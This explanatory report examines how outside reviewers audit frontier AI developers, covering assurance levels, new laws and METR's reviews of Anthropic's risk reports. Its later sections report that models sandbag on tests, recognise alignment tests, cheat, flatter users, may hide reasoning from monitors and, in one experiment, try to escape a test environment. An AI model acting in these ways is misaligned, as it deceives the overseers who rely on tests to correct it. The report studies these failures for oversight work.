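Model tests can still be shallow. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators can only send the model requests and read its replies, as ordinary users do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators also often have little information and time, so their results warrant less confidence.

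The table also includes an audit that Illinois will require from 2028. The policy ratings, the ISO certificate and the Illinois audit are process audits. CAISI and METR test models, as did the two developers that assessed each other. The other two types of review are a mix of both.

| Type of review | Who invites it | Access | Process or model | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy ratings (SaferAI, 2025) | Nobody | Published frameworks | Process, on paper only | The rater |
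| Safety index (Future of Life Institute, 2026) | Nobody, though companies may answer a survey | Public evidence and survey answers | Mostly process, with some public test results | The institute |
| ISO 42001 certification (Anthropic, 2025) | The company | Internal records and staff | Process | Mostly the company |
| Review of a risk report (METR and Anthropic, 2025) | The company | The report and some private information | The company's argument about its model | Depends on the agreement |
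| Government testing before release (CAISI, since 2024) | The company agrees to it | The unreleased model | Model | Depends on the agreement |
| One developer testing another (OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025) | Each company | The other's models | Model | The two companies |
| Illinois audit (from 2028) | The law requires it, but the company picks the auditor | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Process | The company publishes a redacted copy |

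The last column is vague in places because some details are not public. According to Brundage and colleagues, when an assessment uses private information, the parties usually work under a one-off contract that the public cannot see, and the developer can have a good deal of influence over the timing, the scope and what is published.

### How much do the reviewers take on trust?

Two reviews of the same type can deserve very different amounts of confidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to grade how much confidence an audit of an AI developer can give. At higher levels, the auditors depend less on the company's word.

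| Level | Typical length | What the auditors still take on trust | When it might be feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Most of what the company tells them | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Months | The parts they did not sample are like the parts they did, and the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
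| AAL-4 | Continuous | The hardware supply chain and the cryptographic tools are sound | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors concentrate on one AI system. They can query several versions of it, switch some safeguards off and read the model's written reasoning. They also see limited private information about the system and talk to key staff. They rely on the company's written statements for everything else, such as how it trained the model. An auditor at this level might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

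Brundage and colleagues warn that an AAL-1 audit cannot detect capabilities that only sophisticated elicitation would bring out. If a developer underestimates its model because its own tests were too easy, an AAL-1 auditor using standard tests may well make the same mistake.

At AAL-2, auditors spend months reviewing the whole company. They repeat a sample of its internal tests, interview staff in several departments, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This should reveal whether the company reports only its favourable results. It should also reveal whether staff ignore written policies, the kind of problem OSART teams are good at finding.

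Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at AAL-1 because even the strongest reviews were short, covered a single system and left a lot to trust. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report among the first audits to reach that level. Most outside assessments fall short of it, since the evaluators see little or no private information. Companies also change their systems often without letting evaluators back in to check the new version. (Three of the paper's listed authors work at METR, so this is not a wholly independent verdict on METR's work. But they did put it on the lowest of the four levels.)

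Review practice may have changed a little since January 2026. METR now lists a risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October 2026. That is closer to the length of an AAL-2 audit, though length alone would not make it one.

The two upper levels need tools that do not yet exist in a usable form. At AAL-3, auditors must be able to tell whether the company has trained a large model without disclosing it. They would do this by tracking what the company's computing power was used for, a method called compute accounting, which the paper describes as technically challenging. They would also need automatic monitoring that runs for years and the authority to examine anything. Engineers have tested secure environments in which evaluators and companies can protect their secrets from each other, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

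At AAL-4, auditors would assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. This level borrows from the verification of arms control treaties and would require tamper-evident records, physical checks on hardware, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams. Brundage and colleagues consider it infeasible today and think it would probably need a government's involvement. Their dates for both upper levels are guesses that depend on significant investment starting soon.

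Cost is another obstacle. They estimate, very roughly, $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the upper two levels. A company with billions in revenue can afford this, so a shortage of qualified auditors and tools is probably the bigger obstacle.

The levels mainly measure protection against a careless or dishonest company. They are less informative about hazards that nobody has recognised, because even an auditor with complete access to a company's records and models has to decide what to look for.

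### What does the law require?

As of late 2026, no American law in force requires AI developers to undergo an outside audit, though Illinois has passed one that will. The European Union's rules come closest to requiring outside tests of models, but developers can avoid these tests in several ways.

**European Union.** The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose large-scale risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for meeting these duties. Signing is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. But companies that sign promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for those risks.

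The two exceptions apply when the company has already shown that the model is comparably safe to an earlier one, or when it cannot find qualified evaluators despite reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, 2025). A public call open for 20 business days can count as such an effort. If nobody suitable comes forward, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it does not have to cancel the release.

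The code's provisions on access are more demanding than most current practice. They mention access to the model's internal workings and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They also suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is longer than the whole OSART mission to Heysham 2. But much of this applies only "as appropriate", and Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not define appropriate access.

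California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a breach. California's AI policy working group had recommended third-party audits. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, neither California's nor New York's final law included an audit requirement.

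**New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a major revision of it on 27 March 2026. The revised version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists two duties that involve outsiders. Large developers must explain how they use third parties to evaluate catastrophic risks and report how much outside evaluators were involved with each new model. Presumably a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

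**The US federal government.** On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". According to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave three agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies also had to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered" and design a voluntary framework for the developers of those models.

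This tests models, but only for one kind of hazard, and outsiders cannot examine a classified test. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials apparently finalised the framework itself in early August and declined to publish it. The think tank argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index gives some support for that view. It recounts that the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model, Fable 5, within days of its release in June. A company that has watched this happen may not feel free to decline an invitation to cooperate.

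Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) described it that month as the only US AI law that requires third-party audits. Under a draft federal bill, the government would license private auditors for the largest developers, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar idea.

The annual Illinois audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must be technically competent, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking or require that the documents be read on the developer's premises. The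 developer redacts the report itself and then publishes it.

These safeguards for independence are better than those in most current reviews, but the audit's scope is narrower. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and judge whether the company complied with the Act, which largely means publishing a framework and following it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm compliance with the companies' "own standards". An auditor could find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but the Act does not require the auditor to run the test or check whether it was any good.

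*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to consider a trial audit before the duty begins. Some companies may therefore soon invite reviews modelled on this law, and those would also be process audits.

The Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk could lead an auditor to look more closely at the models. A company might be in breach if it wrongly told the public that its model could not help anyone build a weapon. But the Act exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, and a wrong assumption about a model's capabilities will often qualify. TEPCO's assumption about the highest tsunami to expect at Fukushima Daiichi would probably have qualified in 2002, but the case for exempting it would have been much weaker after the company's own calculation in 2008.

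## Would reviewers notice a wrong assumption about what a model can do?

Reviewers can notice a wrong assumption about what a model can do if they examine the evidence for it and not only the company's procedures. In spring 2026, METR examined the evidence for one of Anthropic's assumptions. METR agreed with the assumption but found that Anthropic's own evidence did not establish it. METR's conclusion was soon out of date because it covered only models that Anthropic was already replacing.

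### From a test result to a safeguard

A developer typically goes through five steps to choose safeguards against a danger it fears. For example, a hypothetical developer might worry that its model could break into company networks without human help.

| Step | What the developer does | What a process auditor can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the threat | Writes that the model might break into a network unaided | The description exists and a senior manager approved it |
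| Set a threshold | Decides that one successful break-in on a simulated network will trigger stronger safeguards | The threshold is definite and staff set it before the test |
| Run a test | Gives the model ten attempts | Staff made all ten attempts and kept the logs |
| Read the result | Sees ten failures and concludes that the model cannot do it | The conclusion follows the company's written rule |
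| Choose safeguards | Releases the model with light monitoring | The safeguards match the conclusion |

The auditor could confirm all five steps even if the model could break in. The mistake is in the fourth step, which concludes that the model cannot break in because it did not. If the model succeeded in 20% of attempts, there would still be about an 11% chance of ten failures in a row, and a criminal who made 30 attempts would almost certainly get in.

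A developer can also choose a measure that misses dangerous skills. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model captures patterns in text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this figure does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A model could stay within such a limit and then learn a dangerous skill in the second stage, and an auditor who checked the loss figure would still find it correct.

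### Weak elicitation

In the invented example, the developer was unlucky, and more attempts would have exposed the mistake. Weak elicitation is harder to spot because the model fails every time. The testers may have given it poor tools, too little computing time or confusing instructions, or its safeguards may have made it refuse. Repeating the test then gives the same wrong answer, because it measures how hard the testers tried rather than what the model can do.

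There are few direct measurements of how much ability weak elicitation hides. This is unfortunate because reviewers with good access could correct this error themselves by running a better test.

An internal survey provides some indirect evidence. In early 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Some turned out to have had a different threshold in mind, which makes the result less reliable, but it still suggests that people inside a company can disagree about what a model could do with better tools. METR doubted that staff could judge the upper limit of a model's abilities if they had not used it much.

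Testers can at least remove the obvious obstacles to measuring what a model can do. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The results therefore don't show what an ordinary user could do with the public versions, but they are the right ones for checking a capability assumption, because a developer needs to know what a model can do before deciding how strong its safeguards must be.

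Less obvious obstacles are harder for outsiders to rule out. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the capabilities it measured were not misleading. Asking was sensible, because a developer knows things about its model that an outside reviewer does not, but it means the reviewer's confidence depends partly on the developer's word.

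### Models that recognise a test or fail on purpose

Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test, can make a capable model look incapable. It therefore threatens assumptions about capability more directly than evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness matters more for assumptions about what a model tends to do, because a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test.

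Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tracked both in o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. They read the reasoning that o3 wrote before acting, at successive points in the part of its training meant to make it more capable. Some of this reasoning came from alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of these tests in which o3 wrote that it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though it had not been trained on tests of that kind.

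In capability tests, the same figure stayed at zero throughout. That is fairly reassuring about o3, but it covers only what the model wrote down and only one narrow kind of awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 reasoned more and more about how it would be graded or monitored, including in the capability tests.

They also gave o3 a question-and-answer test in which it learned that a high score would have an unwelcome consequence, such as a decision not to release it. o3 deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples at the end of capability training, and the released version, which had also been through safety training, did so in 10.8%. When they reversed the incentive, so that a low score would block release, they did not see the growth in evaluation awareness that they had seen in the original test.

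If a model could answer 60% of the questions on a capability test but deliberately missed some of those, amounting to 10.8% of the whole test, it would score about 49%. A developer would rarely mistake that score for inability unless its threshold lay between 49% and 60%. A model that sandbagged consistently, or only on the most dangerous questions, would be a much bigger problem, and an average rate from one test is weak evidence of whether a newer model would do that.

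The main way to detect sandbagging so far is to read the model's reasoning. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming strategically. The review also found many cases of cheating, which a tester who looked only at the final scores could easily have missed.

This method works only if models write down what they are doing. In another of o3's tests, which gave it a reason to falsify records, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% of samples before safety training to 0.7% in the released version. Reasoning about oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had started behaving well for good reasons or had stopped writing its reasons down. A reviewer who saw only the figures for the released version could not know that this question existed.

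### From test tasks to real work

A test can measure a model's performance perfectly and still mislead, because the test only resembles the activity that would be dangerous. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how many hours a human expert would need for the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. Developers and reviewers would like to infer from a given time horizon what the model could do in real research or a real cyberattack, but that inference is uncertain.

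One difficulty is that the best models are becoming too capable for the tests to measure. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the model. A few months later, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR's tasks could not measure anything much longer.

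The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with task length. An increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

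How capable a model appears also depends on the kind of task. METR's tests originally consisted mostly of software tasks that a computer can mark. In November 2026 it added tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

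These results suggest that a developer who extrapolates from coding tests may overestimate a model's ability to do research by itself. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a related argument about productivity. Writing code faster doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because researchers also have to choose ideas and find out which ones are good. (Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.)

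But extrapolation can also make a model seem safer than it is. A model with poor judgement might still do serious harm if people supply the judgement, or if the harmful task is easy to check. In a cyberattack, for example, the attacker can tell whether it has worked.

Public tests are especially poor at showing how much AI speeds up the development of more AI. Anthropic argues that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. If so, reviewers who want to check an assumption about automated research need access to the host company's data as well as its model.

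### METR's review of Anthropic's claim

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered automated research and development. A model that could do research by itself might help create weapons, or improve AI faster than people could make it safe. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

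The argument relied on AI research as an early warning for other fields because Anthropic understands that field best. Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, and Anthropic considered this enough to treat the risk as low for now.

Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most of its tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer support this judgement. Anthropic relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff instead, and reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

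METR began its official review on 6 March 2026 and published it in May. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists the private material that Anthropic gave METR: the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review of the risk report and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research. In correspondence, Anthropic also shared examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes.

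METR also drew on material from an earlier invited review. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. For that review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

#### What METR found

METR agreed that the risk was very low and that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. But it did not think Anthropic had shown the public or METR enough to establish that the risk was very low.

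Its most damaging objection was to the survey's answer options. The lowest option for the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 49%. Sixteen such answers cannot show that the probability is very low, even if every respondent is honest.

METR also thought the survey's wording could bias answers towards lower risk. In the opening line, Anthropic told staff that it would use the survey to rule a higher danger level in or out, and it described the capabilities in a table containing the key question as ones "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic then contacted only the five people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of those exchanges.

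One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, but Anthropic had counted this person among those who thought the model fell short. The correct count was 15 participants who put the chance below 50% and one who did not say.

Two of METR's objections went beyond the survey. One was that Anthropic had given no proper argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought that order was likely but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. The other was that Anthropic had considered only full automation, when progress could still become dangerously fast if AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" on whether the lack of full automation was enough to call the risk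 low.

#### Why there are two versions

METR sent Anthropic two versions on 27 April. The original covers the risk report as it then stood. The updated one accounts for corrections that Anthropic was expected to make, so METR dropped two complaints from it. One was about the miscounted participant. The other was that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the tool improvements in the survey question, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. In the summary published with both documents, METR recommends the original.

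Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing.

#### What a process auditor would have found

An auditor checking only the process would probably have found little wrong, because Anthropic had a threshold, asked its staff about it, followed up on surprising answers and wrote down its conclusion. The auditor might have praised the follow-up messages as diligent, whereas METR saw them as a possible source of bias. A reviewer could find the problem with the answer options only by reading the question and considering whether the answers could support the words "very low".

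This is much closer to testing a premise than anything the nuclear review teams are known to have done at Fukushima Daiichi.

Still, Anthropic's evidence was not enough for METR, which accepted the company's conclusion largely because of two facts from outside the risk report. The first was METR's own test results, which it had not collected for this review. Those also left a good deal of uncertainty, since they included the time horizon with an upper limit of 66 hours. The second was that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. That is decent evidence, but a reviewer who had to give a verdict before release would have had only METR's tests and Anthropic's weak survey. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the problems as critical.

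### How soon does a conclusion lapse?

METR's agreement applied to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By the time METR finished the review, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review explicitly excludes. The conclusion was still true of the model METR had examined, but it no longer covered the model that people were most worried about.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude, under human supervision, was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) also reported the August figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as one of three measures that would help outsiders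 follow what happens inside AI companies.

This does not refute the February claim. A figure below 1% in February fits Anthropic's view that its model at the time could not automate research, and even 26% is far from full automation. But anyone who relied on the February conclusion in August would have been using an outdated description of how the company worked.

In its next risk report, published that month, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the private version, however, Anthropic called a factor above two "plausible", and METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's leading indicators, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

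METR reviewed the same section of this new report, again at Anthropic's invitation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

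METR had much more evidence this time. It spent 11 weeks on a wider assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal data and about 15 staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The doubling is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

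METR's objection in the spring about partial automation seems right in hindsight. Opus 4.6's successors had not fully automated research either, so a reviewer who asked only about full automation could have kept giving the same reassuring answer while research sped up.

#### A worked example

Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that some measure of capability doubles every four months. In a year it would double three times and grow 8-fold. Over the four years between WANO's reviews of a nuclear plant, it would double 12 times and grow 4,096-fold.

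A doubling time of four months is realistic for METR's time horizon. Newsroom America reported that figure in November 2026 when it covered METR's latest update. Cotra estimated a slower pace for 2019 through 2025, a little less than two doublings a year, so the table also shows the results for a doubling every six months.

| Time since the review | Growth if the measure doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every six months |
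|---|---|---|
| One year, the interval between Illinois audits | 8-fold | 4-fold |
| Two years, when WANO makes its follow-up visit | 64-fold | 16-fold |
| Four years, the interval between WANO reviews | 4,096-fold | 256-fold |

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times were systematically wrong.

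Over four years, though, a small change in the doubling time makes a large difference. A doubling time 10% longer than four months gives about 1,900-fold growth, and one 10% shorter gives about 10,300-fold. Nobody should expect the trend to hold steady for that long, and a time horizon eight times as long does not make a model eight times as dangerous. The example supports only the more modest point that even annual audits may be too infrequent to keep conclusions about AI capabilities up to date.

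METR's staff also have trouble keeping up. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would be below roughly 15 hours. Early in March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were "getting harder to measure".

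A reviewer can limit a conclusion to certain models or give it an expiry date. Anthropic tried something like the first option when it argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also hold for future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This saves work if the new models are similar, but their similarity is another assumption about capability that somebody has to check.

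#### The British network tests

The AI Security Institute's tests on simulated computer networks show the same speed in a different field. By the institute's account, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat its small, weakly defended network in April 2026. On 1 December, the institute announced that two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, the hardest network it had built.

*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that it completed. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended company.

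A finding that a model cannot do something can quickly go out of date. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt on the same network, Zero Energy. Experts had spent five months building it, but the newer models beat it the first time the institute tested them. The institute had expected it to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). A developer that had chosen safeguards for its next model based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have chosen the wrong ones, even though its test result was accurate and its records were complete.

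## Would reviewers notice a hazard that nobody in the industry has recognised?

Reviewers from the AI industry would probably miss a hazard that nobody in the industry had recognised, and inviting more of them would help very little. In most of the cases known so far, though, somebody had described the danger beforehand, and the people checking the models had no test for it or didn't realise that it was already happening. (Hazards that are still unrecognised cannot appear among the known cases, so this is no evidence that they are rare.)

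### Why would reviewers share a blind spot?

Few organisations can review a leading AI developer, so developers often use the same ones. METR and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have both tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Irregular, a security company, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 and supplied test environments to Anthropic the same year. If one of these organisations misunderstands how to test a model, its mistake can affect several developers.

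Reviewers also work from similar lists of threats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Outside testers of the model's capabilities covered the same subjects. SaferAI rated most developers' safety frameworks close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, so a reviewer who takes the checklist from the host's framework will rarely be prompted to look further.

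The people who write a shared list of dangers can include only those they have thought of, and a reviewer who has ticked every item has no obvious reason to keep looking. A shared list is still useful because it lets reviewers compare models, and because a team with only a few weeks cannot test everything.

### What a shared blind spot does to the numbers

Suppose one reviewer misses 30% of the serious hazards at an AI developer. If three such reviewers worked independently, the share that all three missed would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

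Now suppose that 20% of the hazards are of kinds that none of the reviewers thinks to look for. Each reviewer still misses 30%, made up of those 20% and another 10% missed through haste or bad luck. The other two reviewers would catch nearly all of that 10%, but the three together would still miss about 20%.

| Number of reviewers | Missed by all, if they are independent | Missed by all, if 20% of hazards are in a shared blind spot |
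|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows how misleading agreement between reviewers can be. Someone who read three clean reports and assumed the reviewers were independent would underestimate the share of missed hazards by a factor of more than seven.

A third reviewer who was weaker but had different habits would be more useful than another good one. If the third reviewer missed 60% of hazards but was equally likely to notice any of them, the share missed by all three would fall to about 13%. This is the basic argument for recruiting reviewers from other fields.

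A shared blind spot leads to common-cause failures like the one at Davis-Besse. Nuclear engineers worry about them in equipment too, since a third backup pump gives little protection against a defect that all three pumps share. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the same idea on people in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program separately, then ran a million tests on every version. The programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because the programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

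### Unknown to everyone, or only missing from the list?

A hazard that no one has thought of is very hard to review for. At best, a reviewer can observe a model's behaviour without looking for a particular danger and hope to notice something strange. A hazard that outsiders know about is much easier to find, because the reviewer only has to read more widely or ask the right person. Yet before the Fukushima accident, a government research body had published a warning about tsunamis, and the plant's reviewers apparently never raised it.

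People often call both kinds of hazard "unforeseen" after an accident. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who found the hazard, how, and whether a review of procedures could have found it earlier.

#### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. When they asked the trained model a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave alarming answers about 20% of the time, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o did not do this. The effect disappeared if the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a class on computer security.

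The researchers found this by accident. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers rated the real result as highly surprising. Of the AI cases here, this is the closest to a hazard that nobody had recognised.

A review of procedures could hardly have found it. An auditor might have objected to insecure code in the training data, but only on grounds of quality, because there was no known reason to think it would change a model's opinions about humanity. A reviewer who talked to the model at length might have noticed something, but not reliably. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, and it would have seemed normal to anyone who didn't know the trigger.

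Researchers now know to look for such effects. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems. It would also give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations.

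#### The sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. Users complained within days, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its usual tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and trusted the test and trial results over the testers' impressions.

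Sycophancy was already well known. Researchers had measured it in several companies' AI assistants in 2023, and OpenAI's published rules for its models included one against it. A review of procedures could therefore have caught it. The auditor would only have had to compare OpenAI's rules for model behaviour with its list of pre-release tests, and ask why there was a rule against flattery but no test for it.

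#### Accidental grading of written reasoning

Developers who monitor a model's written reasoning try not to reward or punish the model for what it writes there, because doing so might teach it to hide its intentions. During training, though, other AI systems grade the model's work, and at both OpenAI and Anthropic some of these graders mistakenly had access to the reasoning.

OpenAI found the problem after it built a system to detect such mistakes and ran it over past training. Anthropic traced its own mistake to several misconfigurations in its training software. The mistake exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three Anthropic models (Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6), according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. CoT, or chain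 of thought, is a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI had given Redwood an early draft of its analysis, which concluded that the mistake had probably done little harm, and Redwood mostly agreed. OpenAI had found no easily measured difference in the grades when graders could see the reasoning, and a general score for how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour had stayed fairly constant. Redwood judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had.

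Rare effects remain a concern. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at training tasks. Redwood imagined that the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those attempts, and that the grader had marked it down each time. That would be about 15 attempts per million. Redwood's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error. The model might then have learned to stop mentioning the goal, and neither of OpenAI's measurements would have changed. Redwood thought this kind of suppression plausible but unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%.

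This outside review was useful because the reviewer asked what else could have produced the same evidence. It also led OpenAI to add answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing. But Redwood wrote that the analysis would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting its evidence.

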